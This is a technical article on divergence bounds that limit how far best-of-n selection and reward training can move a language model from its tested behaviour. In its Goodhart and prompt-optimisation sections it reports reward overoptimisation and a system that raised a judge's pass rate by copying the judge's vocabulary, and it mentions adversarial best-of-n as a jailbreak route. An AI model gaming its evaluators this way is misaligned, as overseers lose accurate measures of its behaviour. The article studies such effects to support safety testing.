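# Divergence bounds as limits on how far an optimised AI model can depart from its tested behaviour

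## When a test of one model still holds for an optimised version of it

Developers test a language model before they release it, but the system that reaches users is often different from the one they tested. The developer may have trained it further on a reward (a numerical score for good answers), or may have it generate several answers to each question and show only the one that scores best. A divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, here the distributions of outputs from the tested and released systems. A divergence bound uses this measure to set an upper limit on how much more often the released system can do something that the tested one did rarely. If the limit is low enough, the test results still provide some evidence about the released system.

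Suppose a company runs 30,000 test conversations, each ending in one reply, and finds no harmful replies. By standard statistics, it can be 95% confident that the model gives a harmful reply in fewer than about 1 such conversation in 10,000. The company then deploys the model with best-of-16 selection, in which the system draws 16 replies to each message, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Nobody has tested this system, but a harmful reply can reach the user only if it is among the 16 draws, and the chance of that is at most 16 times the chance on a single draw. So the company can still be 95% confident that the deployed system gives a harmful reply in fewer than about 1 conversation in 600. That figure covers the worst case, in which the scoring model ranks harmful replies above all harmless ones. If it ranks them last, the failure rate is far lower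 than the tested model's, because a harmful reply gets through only when all 16 are harmful.

Best-of-16 is an easy case because multiplying by 16 gives the bound. Further training has no such ready-made multiplier, and divergences are an attempt to supply one.

### The two models and the two rewards

The *base model* is the system that was tested, whether or not it has had instruction training. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means a model without such training.) P is its distribution of outputs, so P(y) is the probability that it answers a given prompt with y. The *tuned model* is the deployed system, with distribution Q. The two can share the same weights, because switching a thinking mode on or off, or changing the sampling temperature (the setting for how random the choice of words is), also gives a new Q. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*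 (2026) compared the safety of the model Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the set-up, such as a different temperature, had a substantial effect on measured safety.

The *true reward* is what the developer cares about. A 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of optimising such quantities gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples. Measuring either requires people to check answers carefully, which is expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict human preferences and optimise its score, called the *proxy reward*, instead.

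One of the two standard ways to optimise it is *best-of-n*, which draws n samples from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Although the method is crude, OpenAI's best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic has experimented with the same idea by sampling several lines of reasoning and using a learned scoring function to choose among them.

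The other way is to train the model itself, usually with a penalty for moving away from P. If the developer maximises the average reward r minus λ times the KL divergence (defined below), the exact optimum is the *tilted distribution*, which Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, writes in this form, up to notation:

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\, e^{r(y')/\lambda}}$$

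At the optimum, each output's probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When λ is small, the divergence penalty is weak and probability shifts strongly towards high-reward outputs. Real training runs only approximate this optimum.

### Measuring how far Q has moved

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The base model gives a plain answer 80% of the time, a polished and better one 19% of the time, and a harmful one 1% of the time. The reward model is flawed and scores the harmful answer highest. The table shows what happens under best-of-16, under a tilt with λ = 0.5, and under a filter that redraws until the proxy reward is at least 1.

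| | Base model | Best-of-16 | Tilted | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (proxy 0, true 1) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Polished (proxy 1, true 2) | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Harmful (proxy 2, true −10) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.21 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Average true reward | 1.08 | 0.19 | −0.67 | 1.40 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
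| Chi-squared divergence | 0 | 4.78 | 4.42 | 4.00 |
| Largest Q/P | 1 | 14.9 | 19.9 | 5 |

Total variation, KL and chi-squared all belong to one family, the *f-divergences*. Each is an average, under the base model, of some convex function f of the ratio Q/P:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y P(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right), \qquad f(1) = 0$$

When the two models agree on every output the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero.

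*Total variation* takes f(t) = ½|t − 1|. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. Under best-of-16 that event is the plain answer, which falls from 0.80 to 0.03, a gap of 0.77. (Some papers leave out the ½ and get twice the number.)

*KL divergence* uses f(t) = t log t, so it is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. For best-of-16, the sum is 0.03 × log 0.035 + 0.82 × log 4.33 + 0.15 × log 14.9, or about 1.51 nats.

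*Chi-squared divergence* takes f(t) = (t − 1)² and is the variance of the ratio Q/P under P. Squaring gives large ratios much more weight than the logarithm in KL does, so the harmful answer supplies about 40% of the chi-squared total for best-of-16, compared with about 26% of the KL total. Adding one to the chi-squared divergence gives the average of Q/P under Q, which is called the coverage coefficient and is 5.78 here. *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and $\chi^2$-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) states that KL ≤ log(1 + chi-squared), which in the example gives 1.51 ≤ 1.75.

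The last row of the table is a *likelihood-ratio cap* M, a number that Q/P never exceeds for any output. It describes the worst case, whereas the divergences describe averages. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that a cap on the ratio also limits KL and other f-divergences. If Q/P is never above M, its average under Q is at most M and the average of its logarithm is at most log M. A small divergence does not imply a small cap, because the average can be small even when the ratio is huge on a rare output.

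The filter has the largest KL in the table but the lowest rate of harmful answers among the optimised systems, while the tilted model has half as much KL and four times as many harmful answers. Only the largest ratio ranks the three systems by harm, because the harmful answer happens to be the one whose probability grew most. In general, KL constrains rare outputs only weakly. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that an action with small base probability p can rise to the order of 1/log(1/p) under a fixed limit on KL, compared with √p under a fixed limit on chi-squared.

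### Goodhart's law, and KL as a measure of optimisation

In the table, the average proxy reward rises under all three methods, while the average true reward rises under the filter and falls under the other two. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. In the extremal kind, selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, acting on the proxy breaks the causal link that made it informative. In the adversarial kind, other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy. The example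 is closest to the extremal kind, because a higher proxy reward goes with a higher true reward among 99% of the base model's answers, but hard selection on the proxy favours the remaining 1%.

If the damage depends on how hard a developer optimises, it would be useful to measure that. Yudkowsky proposed a measure in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. It is the negative base-two logarithm of the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If that share is one in a million, the measure gives about 20 bits of optimisation.

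OpenAI's 2022 post uses KL divergence in the same role. It measures how much optimisation has occurred by the KL divergence of Q from P, and how well it has gone by the average true reward under Q. To justify this use of KL divergence, the post gives a special case. Suppose a system samples from P until an output lands in a subset S, then returns that output. This multiplies the probability of each output in S by 1/P(S) and reduces all other probabilities to zero, so the KL divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, is −log P(S). The filter in the table works this way. Its subset has base probability 0.20, so the divergence is −log 0.20, or 1.61 nats. If S contains the outcomes at least as good as some target, −log P(S) is Yudkowsky's quantity in different units.

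Researchers also use KL divergence partly out of convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots true reward against KL in a synthetic experiment. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models served as proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. When a reader of the forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* asked why the team had chosen KL, one of the researchers answered that they had mostly followed earlier work.

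Gao and colleagues found that KL gave clean, predictable curves for a single method. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they concluded that KL should not be used to compare different methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing either score. It can also change its behaviour substantially through a tiny, targeted shift that adds almost no KL. OpenAI had earlier written that "not all nats are equal". This matters less for a safety guarantee than for a comparison of training methods, since a guarantee needs only an upper limit on the harm that a given divergence allows. But a low KL is not in itself evidence of safe behaviour.

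### Three meanings of "leaving the tested region"

A common worry about optimised models is that they have left the region where anyone tested them. For a language model, this can mean that it produces outputs that never appeared in testing, fails in some specified way more often, or has a higher average loss.

The phrase is useless for raw text if it means new outputs. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor" of language models, the effective number of plausible next tokens (word fragments) at each step. Aligned models were quite predictable, with a branching factor between about 1.2 and 1.3 on a set of science and mathematics questions. The effective number of outputs is the branching factor raised to the power of the length, so even at 1.2, a 300-token answer has about 6 × 10²³ effective outputs. A set of 30,000 test conversations covers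 almost none of them. Short replies do repeat, but if the company reran its long-form tests on the same model, nearly every answer would be new even though the divergence was exactly zero.

A guarantee therefore has to be about something coarser than the exact text. One option is an event, such as "the reply contains working instructions for a weapon", which groups a vast number of outputs into one class whose probability testers can estimate. The other is a *loss*, a number measuring how bad each output is. A coding agent that deletes one file and one that deletes a production database have each failed once, so a failure rate counts them equally, while an average loss can give the second more weight. An event is the special case of a loss that is always 0 or 1, so the same identity covers both: the average loss under Q equals the average under P of the loss multiplied by Q/P. If there is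 no limit on how bad an output can be, a very small shift of probability can raise the average loss by any amount. A guarantee about average loss therefore needs an assumption about extreme losses, which a guarantee about an event does not need.

### What a certificate needs

A *certificate* here is a guarantee with stated assumptions, a numerical limit and a confidence level. It starts from a *base failure rate* ε, an upper limit from testing on how often the base model commits a named failure. In practice, testing cannot establish an arbitrarily small ε. For example, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past user conversations with a candidate model to estimate how often it will misbehave. The work drew on about 1.3 million conversations, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000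 messages.

The certificate also needs a tolerated failure rate δ and a *deviation budget*, the largest divergence from the base model at which the failure rate is guaranteed to stay below δ. The budget is a guess unless a bound relates ε to δ. A likelihood-ratio cap gives such a bound directly. No output is more than M times as likely as before, so the failure rate is at most Mε, which is how 1 in 10,000 became 1 in 600 at the start. Bounds for divergences that average over outputs take more work to derive. Prinster and colleagues observe that users want to declare a level of risk, but the available algorithms take a divergence limit or a penalty weight as input, and people learn by trial and error which settings give which level of risk.

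Finally, the inputs must stay the same. P and Q describe how the two models answer a given prompt, and the comparison averages over one fixed population of prompts. If users bring riskier requests to the new model, the failure rate can rise even when the models are identical. Prinster and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume a stationary environment. OpenAI treats changing prompts as a source of error, since people adapt to what a new model can do, though in its tests imperfect simulation accounted for more of the largest errors.

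The usual alternative is to test again. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends evaluating every accepted update in the configuration that will be deployed, and independently of the scores that selected it. Where retesting is practical, it gives better evidence than any bound because it measures Q directly. The company with best-of-16 would have to generate 480,000 replies to repeat the original test once, and do so again after each later change.

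Whether a bound can replace any of that testing is in dispute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered bounds on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They knew of no technique that provides such a bound and doubted that one would arrive soon, arguing that nobody can in general predict what a deep network will learn from data it has not yet seen. This is a strong objection to a bound computed before fine-tuning. A bound computed afterwards, from the finished P and Q, requires no such prediction, but it does require measuring how far apart the two models are.

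## Choosing the best of n samples: how far it moves the output distribution

With best-of-n, the number of draws alone limits how far Q can move from P, whereas with a fine-tuned model someone has to measure the divergence.

### The density ratio

Assume first that the reward is continuous, so that two draws never tie. Let F(y) be the *reward quantile* of an output y, the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores lower than y. An answer with F = 0.9 beats 90% of what the base model would write for that prompt. Best-of-n returns y when one draw is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. The others do so with probability F(y)^(n−1), and any of the n draws can be the winner, so

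$$\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} = n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}$$

With n = 16, the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely, an answer at F = 0.9 becomes 3.3 times more likely, and an answer at the very top becomes 16 times more likely. Only the top 17% of answers become more likely at all.

The reward enters this ratio through its ranking alone. Doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function, leaves Q unchanged. And whatever the reward is, the quantile of a random draw from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An average under P of any function of the ratio therefore becomes an ordinary integral over u from 0 to 1:

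$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \int_0^1 f\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du$$

For KL divergence, the quantity to average under Q is log n + (n − 1) log u. The winner's quantile u has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which makes the average of log u equal to −1/n, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For chi-squared divergence, the integral gives

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P) = \int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\,du - 1 = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

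The likelihood-ratio cap needs no integral. The ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ is largest at u = 1, where it equals n, so M = n.

Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence but roughly doubles both the chi-squared divergence and the cap. Going from 64 draws to 256 therefore adds only about 1.4 nats, but it quadruples the maximum factor by which selection can raise a rare output's probability.

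### Mroueh's bounds for every f-divergence

Real rewards sometimes tie, and a model's possible outputs are discrete. Mroueh shows that the integral above is still an upper limit in this case, by comparing the rewards with exponential random variables, which are easier to handle. If E has a standard exponential distribution, there is a non-decreasing function T for which T(E) has the same distribution as the reward of one draw. Because T preserves order, applying it to the largest of n independent exponentials gives a variable with the same distribution as the largest of n rewards, a fact that goes back to Alfréd Rényi's work of 1953.

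By the *data-processing inequality*, passing two random variables through the same function, even a randomised one, never increases an f-divergence between them. Here the functions take exponentials to rewards and then rewards to outputs, so the divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most the divergence of the largest of the n exponentials from a single one. Substituting u = 1 − e⁻ˣ turns this bound into the integral already given.

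Mroueh works out the limit for several measures. Besides those already defined, the table includes the Hellinger measure (f(t) = (1 − √t)²), the KL divergence with P and Q swapped, and the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals log(1 + chi-squared).

| Measure | Upper bound | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.55 |
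| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 7.26 | 31.3 | 127 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) × (n−1)/n | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n−1)²/(n+1) | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| KL with P and Q swapped | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 12.2 | 58.8 | 249 |
| Rényi, order 2 | log(n²/(2n−1)) | 0.83 | 2.11 | 3.47 | 4.85 |

Total variation cannot exceed 1, so it differs little between n = 64 and n = 256. The swapped KL divergence grows fastest because it averages under P, and best-of-n almost never returns most of the outputs P produces. A high swapped KL divergence therefore reflects lost variety more than new behaviour.

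The proof assumes that, among outputs with the same reward, best-of-n chooses in the proportions of the base model. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition, but always taking the shortest of the tied answers does not. The bounds hold even without the condition, by a different argument. Any selection rule can return an output from a set A only if at least one draw falls in A, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ if A has base probability a. Best-of-n with a continuous reward reaches this limit for its top-ranked outputs at every value of a, so no other rule can concentrate probability more or have a larger f-divergence. The table therefore also covers a judge that compares all the candidates side by side without scoring them.

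### Why the true divergence is often smaller

For years, researchers treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. OpenAI derived it as an equality in a 2022 post, and Gao and colleagues relied on it in their overoptimisation experiments. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) disproved the equality and showed that the formula is an upper bound. The correction doesn't invalidate certificates, which need only an upper bound. But because the formula can overstate the divergence, published curves of reward against KL made best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

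The proof starts from the exact distribution. When a model has finitely many outputs with distinct rewards, the probability that best-of-n returns y is

$$Q(y) = \Pr\left[r \le r(y)\right]^n - \Pr\left[r < r(y)\right]^n$$

where r is the reward of a single draw from P. In the three-answer example, 99% of draws score no higher than the polished answer and 80% score lower, so best-of-16 returns it with probability 0.99¹⁶ − 0.80¹⁶, or 0.82. An output with substantial probability takes up a whole interval of quantiles, here from 0.80 to 0.99, and its ratio of 4.33 is the average of 16u¹⁵ over that interval. Averaging within intervals smooths out the peaks of the ratio, and smoothing lowers the average of any convex function. That is why the example has a KL divergence of 1.51 nats instead of 1.84, and a chi-squared divergence of 4.78 instead of 7.26.

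In the extreme case, a model has two equally likely outputs and one of them has a higher reward. Best-of-n then returns the higher-reward output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the actual KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. With distinct rewards, the formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. If no output has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 256 is at most 0.00013 nats. The old equality is therefore almost exact for long free-form answers with a finely graded reward, but it fails on short answers. They tested four hand-picked prompts on Google's Gemma 9B, using the model's own log-likelihood as the reward. On prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital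 of France?", the formula was loose even at n of about 20.

Coarse rewards have the same effect on long outputs. If the reward is a pass/fail test that 20% of base outputs pass, best-of-64 nearly always returns a passing output, and it chooses among them in the base model's proportions. It therefore acts as the filter described earlier, with a KL divergence of about log 5, or 1.61 nats, and a largest ratio of 5 instead of 64. This depends on the prompt, because on a prompt where only one output in a thousand passes, best-of-64 still makes each passing output 62 times as likely.

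A KL divergence that has stopped growing can be misleading, because a rare, harmful output may still be becoming much more likely. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, the highest-scoring of five outputs has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. Between n = 20 and n = 100, the KL divergence rises only from 1.37 to 1.41 nats, while the rare output goes from 20 times its base probability to almost 100 times. The KL divergence starts to rise substantially only as n approaches 10,000, when the rare output begins to appear regularly.

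To estimate the true divergence, Beirami and colleagues propose a formula that uses only n and p, the base probability of the output that best-of-n returned:

$$d_n(p) = (1-p)^n\left[\log n + (n-1)\log(1-p) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right] + \left[1-(1-p)^n\right]\log\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

This expression treats the returned output as the top-ranked one, with its full probability p, and everything below it as continuous. The result always lies between zero and the old formula, and its average closely followed the true divergence in their numerical examples. They prove that the expression is an upper bound if p is the probability of the output that is actually top-ranked. In practice nobody knows which output that is. They conjecture that averaging over returned outputs also gives an upper bound, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials support this. I would not put a conjecture in a certificate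 when the older formula is proven and loses little accuracy on long outputs.

The same paper gives an upper bound on how often best-of-n can beat the base model. The comparison uses n + 1 samples from the base model, n for best-of-n and one for the base model itself. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting ties as half a win. That is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. Because the same reward is used to select the best sample and to decide which side wins, even a continuous reward unrelated to quality would produce a 94% win rate at n = 16.

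### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n offers only one coarse control, the number of draws. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, add a second. Their method draws n outputs as before, then picks output i at random with probability

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}$$

As λ shrinks towards zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform, and a uniform choice among draws from P is just another draw from P. For a fixed λ and a growing n, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution with the same λ. (Ordinary best-of-n equals a tilted distribution only for particular reward distributions, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, characterise.)

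Soft best-of-n still picks one of n independent draws, so every bound in the table applies to it. A softer choice should move the distribution less, though, and two further results put numbers on that. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R. Their bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le \log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\lambda}}$$

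The fraction inside the logarithm also caps Q/P. An output is most likely to be selected when it has the maximum reward and all the other samples have zero, and n times that probability is the fraction. With λ equal to the full reward range, the cap is 2.65 at n = 64 and never exceeds e (about 2.72) however many samples the system draws, whereas ordinary best-of-n has no cap that holds for every n.

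The weakness of this bound is that it uses only the range of the reward, and it can be far too high when top scores are rare under the base model or when most outputs score about the same. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, drop the assumption of a bounded reward. They prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model never exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same λ. They also give an upper bound that a developer can estimate from the selection weights:

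$$\hat D = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \log(n w_i)$$

D̂ is the divergence of the selection weights from a uniform choice. It works because a uniform choice would reproduce P, so any departure from P must come from unequal weights. Averaged over many pools of candidates, D̂ is at least the true KL divergence of soft best-of-n, and it exceeds the KL divergence of the tilted distribution by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search by the same researchers suggests that the largest excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

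In the three-answer example with λ = 0.5 and n = 16, soft best-of-n has a KL divergence of about 0.48 nats. Phan and colleagues prove that this can't exceed the tilted distribution's divergence, which is 0.80 here. The general formula for best-of-16 gives a looser bound of 1.84, and the bounded-reward formula, with R = 2, gives 2.53. Under soft best-of-n, the harmful answer appears 9.5% of the time, which is less than under ordinary best-of-16 or the tilted distribution but still nearly ten times its base rate.

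The results of Phan and colleagues assume that the tilted distribution exists and has a finite KL divergence from P, which can be false when rewards have no upper limit. The guarantee also concerns the average of D̂, which a developer can only estimate from a finite sample. In their tests, 16 pools of candidates were enough for a reliable upper bound and 64 tracked the average very closely, but those tests used small artificial distributions. Because D̂ always lies between 0 and log n, a standard inequality for bounded quantities gives a proper confidence limit. With n = 16 and one pool for each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, a margin of 0.11 nats gives 95% confidence for the average over prompts. For ordinary best-of-n, D̂ reduces to log(n/k), where k is the number of candidates tied for the top score, so the same method applies and ties reduce the estimate.

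### What the bounds rely on

Apart from the refinements for soft best-of-n, these limits hold whatever the reward is. The scoring model can be noisy, biased or trained on the wrong data, and its errors can have any distribution. Even if an attacker designed it to pick the worst output in every pool, the cap would still be n. No bound on a trained model is this general, because how far training moves a model depends on the reward, the penalty and the course of the training run. The guarantee weakens as n grows, and for someone who draws 10,000 samples the cap is 10,000. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model.

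The bounds do depend on how the samples are drawn. Suppose a system draws two samples that are not independent, choosing them so that one always comes from the top half of the reward distribution and the other from the bottom half. Each sample on its own still follows P. Picking the better one always gives an output from the top half, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with 0.19 from the formula for two independent draws. The cap of 2 on the probability ratio still holds, because the chance that a given output appears in the pool is at most the sum of its chances on each draw. In general, dependence between n draws that each follow P can raise the KL divergence to log n and the chi-squared divergence to n − 1, but no further.

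The cap fails when later draws no longer follow P. Developers commonly get varied candidates by asking the model for several different answers at once, or by discarding duplicates and drawing again, and both methods make later draws depend on earlier ones. In the three-answer example, asking for three different answers always produces the harmful one, and the flawed reward model always picks it. Its probability rises from 1% to 100%, a 100-fold increase with only three candidates.

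Search that feeds results back into the prompt causes the same problem on a larger scale. In *reflective* prompt optimisation, for instance, a system scores some outputs, rewrites its instructions based on the scores, and generates again. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with selection and with training. A fixed sample count bounds the divergence of best-of-n, but a limit on prompt length gives no useful bound on KL, since a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially and a long addition may change it very little. Wahi reports a production system in which one rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change. Counting the prompts the search tried would not provide a bound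 either, because each new prompt has its own output distribution, which nobody has tested.

Training a model to imitate best-of-n outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2, also removes the guarantee. The trained model only approximates the selected distribution, and it could give some rare output far more than n times its base probability.

Applying the cap requires knowing n, which must count every independent draw that could have reached the user, at every stage. If a server picks the best of 4, a second stage picks the best of 4 such winners, and the user regenerates the reply 3 times and keeps a favourite of the four, then n is 64. A system that samples until the score passes a threshold has no fixed n. It acts as a filter, so if one draw in a thousand passes, the cap is 1,000, even for a reply that passed on the third attempt. A hard limit on the number of attempts restores a cap equal to that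 limit, even when no draw passes and the system returns the last one.

The bound of n also assumes that the safety tests used single draws from the model. If the developer tested with best-of-4 and deploys best-of-16 with the same continuous reward, any output is at most 4 times as likely in deployment as it was in testing. With a different reward this ratio has no limit, because the new scoring model may give high scores to outputs that the old one scored so low that testers almost never saw them.

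## Training on a reward: what the reward gain and the KL penalty say about deviation

A developer who trains a model on a reward has no sample count to limit how far Q can move from P, but usually has the penalty weight λ and the *reward gain*, which is the average reward under Q minus the average under P. Both concern the score that training optimises, even if that score is a poor proxy. The penalty weight gives an upper limit on the divergence if training has worked as intended. The gain gives only a lower limit, so a developer can use it to detect a large deviation but not to rule one out.

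### Why the tilted distribution is the optimum

Penalised training tries to maximise

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

Let Q* be the tilted distribution and let Z be its normalising constant, the average of exp(r/λ) under P. By definition, Q*(y)/P(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ log(Q*(y)/P(y)) + λ log Z. With this expression in place of r, the terms containing P cancel, and what remains is an identity that appears in an appendix to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

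$$J(Q) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on Q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. So Q* is the only optimum, provided Z is finite, and any other policy (a model viewed as a distribution over outputs) has a value of J lower by λ times its KL divergence from Q*. In the three-answer example with λ = 0.5, Z is 2.75 and the highest possible value of J is 0.5 × log 2.75, or 0.51, compared with 0.21 for the base model.

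The tilt multiplies the probability of every output with a given reward by the same factor, so two outputs with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities. An ideal optimiser therefore makes no changes unrelated to the reward, but real training can.

### What the penalty limits

The base model has zero divergence from itself, so J(P) is just its average reward. If the tuned model does at least as well on the penalised objective, then its average reward minus λ times its KL divergence is at least the base average, and

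$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le \frac{\text{gain}}{\lambda}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1, so λ = 0.1 limits the divergence to 10 nats. The inequality holds for any policy whose J is no lower than its starting value, including one from a run that stops before reaching the optimum.

Confirming that J has not fallen requires measuring the KL divergence, since J contains it, and this is the quantity the inequality is supposed to limit. The inequality is therefore most useful before training, when it shows how far a successful run could diverge. After training, it works as a consistency check. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ is 0.1 and the measured divergence is 12 nats, then training has lowered J.

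Both sides of the inequality are averages over the training prompts, so a penalty applied while training a model on mathematics does not limit how its answers to questions about weapons change.

The exact tilt also has a likelihood-ratio cap. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(r/λ) is at most exp(1/λ) and Z is at least 1, so M ≤ exp(1/λ). For λ = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000, which is useless for a base failure rate of 1 in 10,000 because the cap times the base rate is greater than 1. To match best-of-16's cap of 16, λ would have to be 0.36. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent cap for rewards between −B and B, which is exp(2B/λ).

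The cap is lower if the base model already scores well. Let m be the base model's average reward on the prompt. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(m/λ), which lowers the cap to exp((1 − m)/λ).

| λ | Limit on KL (nats) | Cap M, any base model | Cap M if m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 55 |
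| 0.05 | 20 | 490 million | 3,000 |

The last column applies to each prompt separately. On a harder prompt where the base model averages a reward of 0.1, the cap for λ = 0.1 is about 8,100.

Unlike the limit on KL, the cap holds only for the exact tilt. A model can score almost the maximum J and still make a rare output far more likely than the base model does. Suppose training reaches the tilt with λ = 0.1, except that it moves one ten-thousandth of the probability onto a single output whose base probability was one in a trillion. That output is now 100 million times as likely as under the base model. By the identity above, J falls by less than 0.0003, too little to notice in the logs of a training run.

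### How much deviation a reward gain implies

The other route starts from the gain. Since the average under Q of any quantity equals the average under P of that quantity times Q/P, the gain is the average under P of the product

$$\left(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} - 1\right)\left(r(y) - m\right)$$

where m is again the average base reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of the first factor is the chi-squared divergence and that of the second is the variance of the reward, so

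$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(r)\;\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

Rearranged, this bound gives the minimum deviation needed for a given gain. If the gain is measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base model, the chi-squared divergence is at least the gain squared, so a gain of 3 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 9. The only assumption is that the reward has a finite variance under the base model. In the three-answer example, the standard deviation is 0.43. Best-of-16 gains 2.1 standard deviations, so its chi-squared divergence must be at least 4.5, which is close to the actual 4.78. The tilted model gains 1.6, so its divergence must be at least 2.6, which is well below the actual 4.42.

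A bound in terms of KL needs an assumption about extreme rewards. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if, for every number t,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{t(r-m)}\right] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The condition means, roughly, that extreme values of the reward are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A normally distributed reward satisfies it with σ equal to its own standard deviation, and a reward confined to an interval of width R satisfies it with σ = R/2.

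Mroueh derives the bound from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which also follows from the identity for J. Since J(Q) never exceeds λ log Z, setting λ = 1 and replacing the reward by any function f gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^f\right]$$

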